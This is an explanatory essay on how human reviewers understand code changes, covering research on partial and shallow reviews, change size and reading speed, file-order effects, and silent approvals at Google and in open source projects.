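Some teams may already have more changes than their reviewers can handle. According to Meta figures cited in Engineering Enablement's *what are code reviews even for*, a newsletter from the software company DX, the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, mostly because of coding agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and reviewers in some large groups have thousands of reviews pending. The figures are second-hand, and they don't show how much of the delay comes from the number of changes and how much from the time it takes to understand each one.

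A shortage of people who understand the code can also cause the wait. An expert needs less time to read a change, but other authors want the same expert. MacLeod and colleagues note that a less experienced reviewer is often available sooner. According to Bosu and colleagues, however, a reviewer who has never seen the file will make a smaller proportion of useful comments. Bacchelli and Bird wrote that they could always trace time and scheduling problems back to understanding. That is a lot to conclude from 17 interviews, since an expert who could understand the change in five minutes may still be unavailable for days.

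## How reviewers build an understanding and where they stop

Surveys and tool logs show little about what reviewers do between opening a change and giving a verdict. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten reviewers over video calls as they reviewed 25 changes from their own queues. The reviewers thought aloud while the researcher mostly kept quiet, then answered questions about what they had done. Sessions lasted about an hour and usually included a short review and a long one.

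The researchers looked for people whom others recommended as great reviewers or who had at least ten years of reviewing experience. Six came through their employers after colleagues recommended them, and one participant recommended a seventh. The other three were an author of books on software quality, an engineer who makes videos about reviewing, and a reviewer the researchers knew from an earlier study. Most of the ten had more than ten years of professional experience and reviewed code every day.

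### Letovsky's model of understanding code

Gonçalves and colleagues interpreted the sessions using a model from Stanley Letovsky's *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987). Letovsky had recorded professional programmers as they tried to understand a program, and studied their questions and guesses. In his model, programmers combine what they already know with sources such as the code and its documentation to build a mental model, their own picture of the program.

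*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995), a survey of program comprehension theories, describes three layers in the mental model. The specification layer holds the program's goals, and the implementation layer holds its functions and data. The annotation layer links each goal to the code that achieves it, though some links may be missing.

In the date function example, the reviewer can link the new error to its goal of stopping invoices from going out without a due date. Suppose the author has also added a line to the overnight import. The reviewer understands what the line does but can't link it to a goal, so his mental model is incomplete. He can start from a goal and look for code that serves it, or start from the line and work out its purpose. Programmers switch between these directions depending on which seems likely to teach them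 more, and researchers call this an opportunistic strategy.

Letovsky's model describes someone trying to understand a program as it stands. Gonçalves and colleagues extended it to cover review, where the reviewer often knows the system already and has to fit the change into what they know. A reviewer may also compare the change with two imagined versions, the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal. Reviewing also adds to the reviewer's knowledge, and their comments inform the author and other reviewers.

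The extended model is a useful way to organise the observations, but the sessions don't test it. The researchers chose Letovsky's model after collecting the data, then sorted the transcripts using its categories. One researcher did most of this work, and a second checked parts of it.

### From context to a way of reading

In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by gathering context. Reviewers used the title and description in 21 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the earlier discussion of the change in 10. In a fifth of the sessions, they also had to look at other changes. Reviewers needed to gather less context when they had helped write the original issue or had agreed on a solution with the author in advance.

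In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) describe reviews that began the same way. One of the researchers sat beside ten developers at a software company during 34 reviews. The developers first chose a change and found out who had written it and why. They rarely returned to those questions once they had moved on to analysing the code. Slightly less than half of the questions that the researchers identified in the transcripts were about understanding the change or its context. The rest were about judging the code and deciding what to do next. These are counts of transcript passages, so they don't show how reviewers divided their time.

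After gathering context, most of the reviewers Gonçalves and colleagues watched read small changes from top to bottom. This was the main method up to a change of 176 lines in six files, and reviewers of larger changes usually used other methods. The 176 lines are not a precise threshold, because the paper orders the reviews by number of files. One reviewer split a 250-line change into chunks although it touched only three files. Another, reviewing 79 lines spread over 12 files, started with the most important part. The number of files may matter as much as the number of lines, but 25 reviews are too few to separate the two. Line counts can also be misleading. The largest change had 34,520 lines, mainly because it included a generated file.

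Some reviewers chose their order by difficulty. In five reviews they began with the easy parts, such as renamed variables, documentation and generated files, to get them out of the way. In two others they began with the core of the change and followed the program's data and execution from there.

Reviewers also divided the change into chunks by file, by functional area, or by commit (a smaller set of edits that the author had saved separately). One reviewer went commit by commit, as the author's description suggested. Two reviewers sometimes liked to read the tests first because tests show what the author intended, while another preferred to read them last.

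Dividing a large change into chunks makes it manageable, but the reviewer can lose the overview. Spreading a review over several sittings causes a similar problem. In about a third of the interrupted reviews that Heander and colleagues observed, the reviewer started again from the beginning.

In four of the 25 reviews, reading the change was not enough, so reviewers also tested it themselves. Depending on the change, they ran individual functions, checked that the system still worked on their own computer, tried out the new interface or investigated a failed automated check.

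### Comparing the change with an expected solution

Many reviewers had an idea of the solution before they saw the code. One read the title of a change that introduced a counter for "lazy loads", which happen when a program fetches data only once it needs it. The reviewer guessed that the author would count the lazy loads for each request and log the result, and the code did that. Another reviewer said of a change, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". Five of the ten reviewers stressed that agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand makes review more efficient, because they then only have to confirm that the code matches the agreed solution.

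Reviewers did not insist on their ideal solution. One would accept a solution he didn't necessarily think was better, as long as it solved the problem and would not create extra work later.

An expectation can also lead a reader to accept the wrong explanation. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, gave six professional programmers a personnel-records program of about 300 lines and asked them to add a way of restoring deleted records. The existing code for deleting a record ended by setting a variable to zero. According to the documentation, this variable held the position of the current record, or zero if there was none.

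One programmer found the line very confusing, so he traced the variable through the program until he discovered that the zero prevented a search routine elsewhere from taking a shortcut back to the deleted record. A more experienced programmer explained the line at once from the documentation, reasoning that the record was gone, so the variable should show that there was no record. His explanation was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program searched the database when it did not need to.

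These programmers were modifying code, not reviewing it, and the mistake only made the program slower. But the episode shows how someone can stop too early without noticing, because the programmer with a ready explanation had no reason to keep looking as the confused one did. Von Mayrhauser and Vans note that many experts recognise familiar patterns in code without analysing it in depth. This saves time when the code is conventional, but it is riskier when a line looks conventional and does something else, as in the personnel program. A reviewer who has agreed on a solution in advance may be especially likely to see that solution in the code.

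### A review of 3,888 changed lines

One of the longest reviews shows how these methods fit together. The change added 3,848 lines and removed 40 across 36 files of an open source project. The reviewer, P5 in the paper, was looking at the change for the second time.

P5 began with the context and then divided the change into chunks. For some chunks, P5 checked how the author had dealt with comments from the earlier round. This is efficient, but it can miss problems in places that drew no comments, including problems caused by the author's corrections. P5 therefore finished by reading the whole change from top to bottom to check that it was consistent, then submitted comments without approving the change or formally requesting corrections.

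At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan planned for preparation, 3,888 lines would take about 31 hours. Sessions in this study lasted about an hour and usually included another review. P5 already knew the change and may have needed only a glance at some of the lines, but the final reading must still have been very fast. At that speed, P5 could check whether the parts fitted together but could hardly establish that each one was correct.

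The review ended with comments, so P5 could still learn more in a later round. P5 said that one question needed an answer before approval, "but I can live without it today", though the paper does not tie the remark to this change. On this view, a reviewer can leave a review incomplete as long as they remember what is missing and return to it before approving.

### Four scopes of review

Gonçalves and colleagues use "scope" to mean how complete and deep a reviewer's understanding is, and they observed four kinds. Suppose the developer of the date function had also edited all 30 of its callers. The table shows what each scope could look like for this larger change.

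| Scope | What the reviewer understands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole change | Works through the function and every edited caller |
| Focused | Certain aspects, such as the overall logic or the reviewer's own area | Checks only how customers will see the new error |
| Partial | Some sections, sometimes because the review ended early | Reads the edits to invoicing and leaves the rest |
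| Shallow | The change only superficially, with a verdict based on other signals | Sees that the tests pass and relies on a colleague who knows the code |

The researchers inferred these scopes from what reviewers said and did. They did not separately test whether a reviewer's understanding was correct, so a "full" review could still contain a mistake like the one in the personnel program. They also defined a full review in terms of the code changes, so a full review of the original ten-line date edit would not have to include its callers.

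Reviewers gave several reasons for stopping short of a full review. Some expected another round, and one explained that he could skip files without comments on a repeat review. Others counted on colleagues with more relevant expertise. Complexity was a fundamental reason. When asked about reading only part of a change, P5 said it was "impossible to fit" into one's head. Reviewers also stopped when they felt further comments would add little, or when they ran out of time or energy.

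Heander and colleagues offer a broader explanation of why reviewers stop, comparing code review to how fire commanders make decisions, which the psychologist Gary Klein studied. An experienced commander recognises the kind of situation he is in and takes the first action that seems likely to work, without listing every option. Similarly, a reviewer reads until they know enough to choose the next step, which may be to comment, ask someone, or approve. The comparison fits what the developers did, but the researchers developed it from the same 34 reviews and haven't tested it on others.

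A team lead gave the clearest description of a shallow review, saying that he trusts the automated tests when a change is "really really big". The two changes he reviewed for the study had 2 and 250 lines, so he seems to be describing his habits rather than a review the researchers watched.

Gonçalves and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 reviews had each scope. The *Replication Package for Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which they published with the study, includes the transcripts, so other researchers could try to count. The counts would be weak evidence about reviewers in general. If five of 25 randomly sampled reviews were shallow, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 41 percent. The actual sample was not random, and it came from only ten people, one of whom contributed four reviews.

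The direction of the sample's bias is also unclear. Good reviewers who know that someone is watching may be more thorough than usual, and one participant said he possibly was. But experienced reviewers also know more shortcuts and may receive the most complicated changes.

A small, selected sample is better at showing that something happens than how often it happens. If reviewers known for being excellent sometimes settle for a partial or superficial understanding, inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

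The study contains much less evidence about approvals, because only five of the 25 reviews ended in one. Four of those changes had 41 lines or fewer, and the fifth had 421 lines that the reviewer had seen before. The researchers saw reviewers read large changes incompletely but almost never saw them approve one, so these sessions can't establish how common such approvals are.

### When each person understands a part

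A reviewer's incomplete understanding may be reasonable if other people fill the gaps. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that what the author and reviewers understand together can matter more than whether any one reviewer understands everything. For the date function, the author knows why the change is necessary, one reviewer knows invoicing, another knows the sign-up form, and tests cover the overnight import. Together they may understand the change better than one reviewer who tried to learn all four areas in an afternoon. Requiring everyone to understand everything would also take more of the experts' time, which is often scarce.

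This fits how many developers see their work. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers describe code quality as a responsibility the team shares. One reviewer in the study by Gonçalves and colleagues said that if he didn't understand a piece of application code, he would work it out, ask about it or leave it to a reviewer who could go deeper.

The argument depends on the parts that reviewers check together covering the whole change, which is less likely if nobody has agreed who will check what. Suppose two reviewers each have time to read 15 of the 30 callers. If they divide the list between them, they cover all 30. If each picks 15 at random, an average of 7.5 callers will go unread. If both start at the top of the list, 15 will go unread. If each leaves the callers to the other, nobody will read any, but the approvals would look the same in all four cases.

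The voting system at the company that Heander and colleagues studied lets reviewers express some of this. A vote of +1 means the reviewer approves but wants someone else to look, and +2 means the change is ready to merge. Of the 34 reviews, 14 ended in +1 and 11 in +2. The +2 reviews took a median of five minutes, and none took more than 17. One developer gave +2 to a small change because he trusted its author and himself, and decided that nobody else needed to read it.

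But the votes don't show which parts of the change a reviewer has checked. One developer saw that a colleague had already voted +1 and decided he could give +2, since the change looked reasonable to him too. If the colleague had voted +1 because she was unsure about one file, he might not have known to look there. The company's system adds votes together and allows a merge at a total of +2, so two reviewers who each vote +1 to ask for someone else's opinion could together approve the change. Heander and colleagues don't report that this happened.

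Reviewers also relied on authors. Like many Google engineers, several voted for a change and trusted the author to make the corrections. The tool blocks a merge until someone has marked every comment as resolved, but the author can do that. This trust is most reasonable when the reviewer knows the author's strengths and weaknesses. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that these are harder to know when a language model wrote the code.

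There is some evidence that code reviewers leave work to each other. At Meta, Rigby and colleagues studied changes that were sent to a whole team for review without naming anyone. They suspected a bystander effect, in which each member of a group is less likely to act because someone else might. To counter it, they picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the change to that person. They concluded that the effect was real and that naming a reviewer largely removed it, and Meta adopted the method for all such changes.

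*The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) reports that between 16 and 66 percent of changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. The number who didn't respond rose with the number invited, and the paper suggests that people may stay out of a review because they expect others to do it. Much of the increase could also come simply from inviting more people who might not respond. If everyone ignored one invitation in five regardless of who else was invited, the chance that at least one person wouldn't respond would be 20 percent with one invited reviewer and 59 percent with four.

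Both studies examine whether someone takes part in a review, not how carefully they read once they start. A reviewer who has accepted an assignment may feel more responsible than one of many people on a mailing list. But they may also find it easier to skip parts of the code, because colleagues will notice a missing review sooner than an unread file.

Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that review tools let reviewers state the scope of their review. The invoicing expert could then approve the date change with a note that she had read only the invoicing code, and the next reviewer would know that the sign-up form still needed checking.

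## How size, file order and memory limit what reviewers notice

A reviewer can miss a fault because she never looked closely at the code that contains it, or because she read the code without understanding it. In the date function example, one reviewer might skip the sign-up form. Another might read the form's code without realising that customers can leave their date of birth blank. Both would approve the change, and customers would see the error, but a reminder to check the form would help only the first reviewer.

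Researchers can partly separate these two failures by telling reviewers what to look for. Braz and colleagues did so in an online experiment on improper input validation, a flaw in which a program accepts outside data without checking that it is safe. The 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code with such a flaw, then reviewed it again after the researchers warned them about it. A significant number of those who had missed the flaw found it after the warning, so they could recognise it but had not been looking for it. Many others could not find it unless the code suggested a familiar kind of attack, which points to a gap in their knowledge. Every participant received the warning, so the experiment can't show how many would have found the flaw just by reading the code again.

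In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find vulnerabilities that the researchers had planted in Anchor CMS, a web application. According to a HackerNoon summary of this and related studies, developers can identify certain security problems in review, such as cross-site scripting (where an attacker gets a website to run harmful code in other people's browsers), but their effectiveness is relatively low, so reviewers can evidently miss security flaws even when they know to look for them.

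### Change size and reading speed at Cisco

A 2006 study at the network equipment maker Cisco produced specific limits on how much code to review at once and how fast to read it. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code. SmartBear, which made the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 of their reviews, covering 3.2 million lines, and summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The developer Conley reads the full account more sceptically in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*.

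SmartBear measured defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines of code. It averaged 32 and fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Density was above average for reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour, but below average in 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. SmartBear concluded that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". It recommended reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the absolute maximum, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

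The reviews at Cisco were often much larger than recommended. They averaged 1,280 lines (3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews), more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous reviews could account for much of that.

Defect density may have dropped for large changes because reviewers missed more, or because those changes contained fewer defects per line, for example if they included long stretches of repetitive code. As in the Microsoft studies, nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The defect records in the tool were also unreliable, so SmartBear read the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews and counted every edit that would not have happened without the review. Reviewers had found nothing in 61 percent of the sample.

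The link between speed and detection is open to a similar objection, because finding a defect can itself slow a review down. Two reviewers might each read 200 lines in 20 minutes. If one finds nothing, her rate is 600 lines an hour. If the other finds three defects and spends another ten minutes describing them, her rate is 400 lines an hour. The slower review has the higher defect density, even though both reviewers read the code at the same speed.

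Another of SmartBear's figures suggests that reviewers of large changes ran out of time. SmartBear advised teams to expect about 15 defects per hour of review, and the rate was below 20 in 94 percent of reviews, whatever the size of the change. A reviewer who stops after an hour with 15 defects has found 75 per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, but only 15 per 1,000 in a 1,000-line change. On this account, reviewers of large changes understand code as well as anyone else but spend less time on each line.

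There is reason for caution about the study's claim that lightweight reviews work as well as formal inspections, because SmartBear has used the study to promote its review tool and Cisco ran no formal inspections for comparison. The weaker claim, that reviewers find fewer defects per line when they go through a lot of code quickly, is plausible and fits the data. The exact limits of 200 and 400 lines are much less certain.

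### Estimating how long a change takes to read

A simple formula gives a rough reading time:

hours = changed lines ÷ lines read per hour

At 400 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes 2.5 hours. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Lines per hour | Where the rate comes from | Time for 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Fagan's planning figure for preparing an inspection | 8 hours |
| 300 | SmartBear's upper limit for the best detection | 3 hours 20 minutes |
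| 400 | Roughly the speed above which detection at Cisco was usually below average | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | The speed at which SmartBear doubted that anyone was reading | 1 hour |

For tool-based review, 400 lines an hour is the best-supported of these rates because it comes from measurements of actual reviews. Fagan's figure was for planning a different procedure. But 400 is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate, so the 2.5 hours should be treated as a minimum. If reviewers also stop after an hour, as SmartBear advised, they need three sittings and may have to refresh their memory of the earlier code.

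Any single review rate is misleading, partly because reviewers differ so much. At Cisco, reviewers sometimes took very different amounts of time over the same code. In the analysis, neither the size of the change nor its author clearly explained their speed.

The formula also counts only the lines in the diff. For the ten-line edit to the date function, it gives a minute and a half, but reading the 450 lines around the 30 callers would take another 67 minutes at the same rate. It overestimates the time when a change consists mostly of generated files or renamed variables, which a reviewer can skim. A better estimate would use the number of lines the reviewer needs to read, changed or not, but she often doesn't know that number until she has started.

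### Faults that span several places

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer has to keep track of what she has read, and her working memory, which holds information during a task, has limited capacity. *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 participants. Those with greater working memory capacity tended to be better at finding delocalized defects, which a reviewer can identify only by combining information from separate parts of the code. The link was weak for other kinds of defects.

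The sign-up error is a delocalized defect, because the date function and the form each look reasonable on their own. The reviewer can see the problem only if she reads the form while remembering what the function now does. She may look carefully at both and still not connect them, so a tool that confirmed she had opened both files would not show that she understood the change.

Baum and colleagues also found in a controlled experiment that participants performed significantly better on small changes, which supports the Cisco result. But their finding on memory is only a correlation, and people with greater working memory may differ in other ways that help them review code. Dividing a change into chunks, as experienced reviewers do, can separate the two halves of a delocalized defect.

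### Files that appear later in the list

GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers work down the list. In slides that summarise an earlier study, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews. When they moved between files, they went to the next one in the list almost 40 percent of the time.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether a file's place in the list affects how well people review it. They first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of edited lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. Only 26,685 of the pull requests had review comments, so the pattern comes from a minority of changes.

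They then ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files, with one planted fault in the first file and another in the last. For some participants, the researchers renamed the files so that the two faulty ones swapped places.

One fault was in a function that calculates discounts. According to the comment above it, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10 percent off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement in a calculation of shipping costs, which made the program charge British customers twice the correct amount.

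| Planted fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount leaves out level 2 | 34 of 56 (61 percent) | 18 of 50 (36 percent) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52 percent) | 24 of 56 (43 percent) |

The odds of detecting the discount fault (the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64 percent lower when the file came last. For the missing "break", the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A later paper, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), cites the experiment as showing that reviewers are 64 percent more likely to detect bugs in the first file than in the last, but doesn't mention that one of the two faults showed no clear effect.

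The discount result is good evidence that reviewers failed to look closely. The researchers assigned the file order at random, so participants who saw the discount file last should have been just as capable of understanding it. The function and the comment that contradicts it were next to each other, and reviewers had no links between the two faulty files to remember. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Tiredness may also have made the last file harder to understand, though about three-quarters of participants said that a fault's position had not influenced whether they found it.

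The experiment also shows that a small change doesn't guarantee a good review. The five files together had fewer than 300 lines, within SmartBear's maximum, yet 30 of the 106 participants found neither fault. Reviewers at work might do worse, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes reviewing.

Rahman and colleagues looked for the same effect in the later history of 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to modify it included a bug fix in that file. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5 percent in thirtieth position. The association is in the expected direction but extremely weak, with a correlation of 0.022.

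The measure is crude. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in the developers' descriptions, and counted more than half of all files as having a missed bug. Some of those fixes must have repaired problems that were not in the earlier change, or that no reviewer could have seen there. Such errors could hide a larger effect of position. The directory names that determine alphabetical order also tend to reflect what the files do, so the small difference might have nothing to do with review.

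In the same study, each additional file in a pull request lowered any particular file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7 percent, so ten additional files lowered them by about 60 percent. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as reviewers spreading their attention more thinly. But a reviewer who writes three comments on every change, regardless of size, would produce a similar pattern even if they read every file with equal care.

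### Whether the remedies help reviewers find more faults

Most proposed remedies address either how much a reviewer has to take in or where she directs her attention. Only some studies of these remedies measured whether reviewers found more faults.

| Remedy | Limit it addresses | Effect on finding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Reading time and working memory | Better performance in an experiment, but mixed results in project histories |
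| Splitting composite changes | The difficulty of matching edits to purposes | Better understanding, with no measure of detection |
| A different file order | Less attention to later files | Improved detection of one planted fault out of two |
| Warnings and checklists | Not thinking to look for a kind of fault | Warnings helped many reviewers, and checklists made the search more efficient |
| Notes from the author | Having to work out the change alone | Unclear |

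*Does Order Matter?* gives some reason to doubt that smaller changes are reviewed better. In the project histories it examined, files in pull requests of two or three files had a missed-bug rate of more than 60 percent, about the same as in pull requests of more than 20. The rate was lowest, at 35.1 percent, in pull requests of exactly ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, though they warn against treating ten files as a target. Another possible explanation is that many small changes repair troublesome files, which soon need repairing again.

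Splitting a change can also separate edits that affect each other. If the author of the date function submitted the edits to its callers separately, each diff would be easy to read, but the reviewer would have to remember the function's new behaviour from one review to the next.

*Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) presents a program that splits composite changes automatically. It first puts edits that affect only formatting into one group. It then groups edits that depend on each other when the code runs, and edits that follow the same pattern, such as the same correction in five places. Tao and Kim tested it on 78 composite changes from four open source projects. In 54 cases, it produced exactly the same groups that three people had agreed on by hand.

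In an experiment, 18 computer science students answered questions about 12 of those 54 changes. Each student saw half of the changes in the usual file-by-file view and half in the program's groups. Their average score was 18 percent higher with the groups, 9.40 compared with 7.94. They took slightly longer with the groups, 41 minutes compared with 36, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

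Most of the questions asked what a change did or why the author had made it, so the scores mainly measure understanding. The students also saw only changes that the program had split well. With the other 24 changes, reviewers might have had to work out why the program had separated related edits or combined unrelated ones.

One example from the paper shows how splitting a change could help reviewers notice mistakes. A developer working on Ant, a tool for building software, renamed a function's input but forgot to update the line that used it. The tests did not catch the mistake, and the same developer corrected it soon afterwards. Tao and Kim's program separated the faulty edit from the main change and put it in a small group, where a reviewer would have been more likely to notice it.

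Many developers dislike reviewing files in alphabetical order. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that only 10.2 percent considered it the best order, while 63.9 percent worried that it might make them miss bugs. Some reviewers already use a different order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6 percent, the first reviewer's comments did not follow alphabetical order. These reviewers also commented on a larger share of the files. However, people may not comment on files in the order they read them, and careful reviewers may be more likely to jump between files in the first place.

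Reordering files can shift a reviewer's attention to a different file without increasing their total attention. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, putting the discount file first put the shipping file last. Participants who saw the discount file first found 52 percent of the faults they could have found, compared with 44 percent for the others. The difference is modest and depends on the researchers knowing where the faults were.

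Bouraffa and colleagues describe another experiment, with 93 developers, on reading the tests before the rest of the code. Developers who read the tests first found a larger share of the faults in the tests than the other developers did, and the same share of the faults in the production code. A tool that correctly identified the riskiest files and put them first could work better than putting the tests first. Ordering files by the number of edited lines brought problematic files nearer the top in one project, but that alone doesn't show that reviewers would find more of the problems.

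Braz and colleagues' experiment suggests that a specific warning can help reviewers who have the necessary knowledge. At work, though, nobody can warn a reviewer about a fault that hasn't been found yet. Other reviewers' comments may help in a similar way to a warning. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw a comment that pointed out one bug. The comment reminded them to check for a problem they don't usually look for and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not distract them from other kinds of bugs.

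A checklist gives general reminders of this kind. A University of Zurich study with 70 participants found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. A reviewer can be more efficient and still find fewer faults, for example if she finds two in 20 minutes instead of three in 40. Checklists also help a reviewer decide where to look more than they help her understand what is there. The question "Does any caller rely on the old behaviour?" would lead her to the sign-up form, where she would still have to work out what happens when the date is blank.

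**Notes from the author.** In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author added explanatory notes before the review began. Reviewers never found more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines in these changes, and most often they found none. The authors may have corrected their mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have trusted the notes and stopped asking questions.

SmartBear read a sample of the annotated reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or questioned other parts of the code. Conley leaned towards the second, since in his experience a reviewer with a guide is less inclined to disagree. He wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, but the study did not report this.

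## How common approval without full understanding is

Reviewers at Google approve most changes without any written comments. Sadowski and colleagues reported this in 2018 after analysing the logs of about nine million reviewed changes. Logs like these can't show how often reviewers approve changes they don't understand.

### Nine million changes at Google

More than 25,000 people wrote and reviewed these changes between January 2014 and July 2016. The researchers left out changes that had no reviewer and tried to filter out those made by automated processes. They also interviewed 12 employees, who had worked at Google for between one month and ten years. Finally, they surveyed 98 engineers who had recently submitted a change, and 44 gave valid responses.

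| Measure | Result at Google |
|---|---|
| Lines modified | Median of 24, with over 10 percent of changes modifying a single line |
| Files modified | One file in over 35 percent of changes, fewer than ten in about 90 percent |
| Reviewers | Median of one, with more than one in fewer than 25 percent of changes |
| Rounds of revision | At most one in over 80 percent of changes |
| Wait for first feedback | Median of under an hour for small changes, about five hours for very large ones |
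| Length of the whole review | Median of under four hours |
| Time each developer spends reviewing | Median of 2.6 hours a week, average of 3.2 |

A quick approval without comments isn't necessarily careless for a 24-line change. At 400 lines an hour, the rate from the Cisco study, a reviewer can read the whole change in less than four minutes.

The weekly figures are also consistent with careful reading. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, so someone at the median for both changes and reviewing time would spend about 39 minutes on each change. This is a rough estimate, partly because the researchers counted pauses of up to ten minutes between actions as reviewing time. It is also an average, so the same reviewer could have spent two minutes on each of three changes and two and a half hours on the fourth.

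Google's review tool records when someone opens a change, views the diff and approves it, so the company could look for large changes that someone approved within seconds of opening them. Sadowski and colleagues used these records to estimate weekly totals for each developer, and those totals can't reveal such cases.

### What Google's developers said about review

In the interviews, Google employees described five kinds of "breakdown", or problems with particular reviews:

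- Distance between the author and reviewer, either geographical or between teams, led to delays and misunderstandings.
- Some comments had a harsh tone, and some people used their power as reviewers to drag out a review or withhold approval.
- People disagreed about whether code review was the right place to discuss design.
- Reviewers didn't always know what had prompted a change, for example whether it was an urgent repair or merely "nice to have".
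- The tool didn't always support a team's own rules, such as how many reviewers had to approve.

Only the fourth directly concerns understanding. This doesn't show that Google's reviewers find understanding easy, because the researchers were looking for other problems. Earlier studies and their own experience as engineers had already convinced them that understanding the code is a major hurdle.

All 44 respondents to the survey agreed that code review at Google is valuable, 30 of them strongly, and internal surveys found that 97 percent of developers were satisfied with the review tool. Only 24 respondents agreed that the review of their recent change had been a good use of their time, while 14 were neutral and six disagreed. Most thought they had received the right amount of feedback, but only two said that the comments had found a bug.

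These answers came from authors, who can judge whether a review was fast and its comments helpful but usually can't tell what the reviewer understood. An author may be pleased with an approval that arrives within the hour even if the reviewer only glanced at the code.

One of Google's first employees told researchers that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. A reviewer who approves code they can't follow defeats that purpose, even if the code has no bugs.

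### Seven poor review practices

In *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, Doğan and Tüzün (2022) identified seven bad reviewing practices from 20 academic studies and 19 other sources, such as company blogs and project guidelines. They call these practices "smells", a programmers' word for signs that something may be wrong. They asked 32 experienced developers about the practices, then counted how often they occurred in 226,292 merged changes from eight open source projects, including Qt, LibreOffice and TensorFlow.

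The percentages below combine their counts for all eight projects.

| Practice | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Nobody except the author reviewed the change | 35 percent of changes |
| The change lacked a proper explanation or a link to the issue behind it | 33 percent of changes |
| The review took more than two days | 24 percent of changes |
| The change was too large to review well | 7 percent of changes |
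| The author and reviewer went through more than three rounds | 5 percent of changes |
| One reviewer handled at least half of an author's changes | 28 percent of frequent authors |
| The reviewer approved without paying much attention (an "LGTM review") | Not counted |

Overall, 72 percent of changes had at least one of the first five problems. This figure does not measure the share of poorly understood changes, since a review can take three days just because the reviewer was on holiday.

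Doğan and Tüzün left LGTM reviews, the practice most relevant to understanding, out of their count. All 32 developers accepted their definition of an LGTM review, and when asked how often they came across the practice, 15 rated it at least three out of five. But many seriously doubted that anyone could detect it accurately. One pointed out that reviewers sometimes approve immediately because they find nothing wrong, which would look like the bad practice although it isn't.

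The first row of the table shows another difficulty with using logs. In Qt, whose guidelines forbid people from approving their own changes, 4 percent of changes had no reviewer other than the author. In LibreOffice, whose guidelines let core developers approve their own changes, the share was 60 percent. A study that counted these changes as silent approvals would include many that were approved by their own authors, who presumably understood the code.

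### What a silent approval can show

In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) compared reviews with and without comments in a subset of pull requests from five large software projects. Of the pull requests, 64.7 percent had comment-free reviews. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they judged superficial reviews to be 3.5 times as frequent among the comment-free ones.

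A ratio alone doesn't show how common superficial review is. If the ratio holds for all the pull requests and 2 percent of the commented reviews are superficial, then so are 7 percent of the comment-free reviews and about 5 percent of all reviews. If instead 20 percent of the commented reviews are superficial, those figures rise to 70 percent and about 52 percent. Someone who assumed that a comment-free review was superficial would be wrong 93 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent of the time in the second.

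The ratio may also be too high. People who judge past reviews by hand have to rely mostly on what the reviewer left behind, so a careful review without discussion can look superficial. A superficial review also doesn't always mean the reviewer failed to understand the change, since a glance is enough to understand a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

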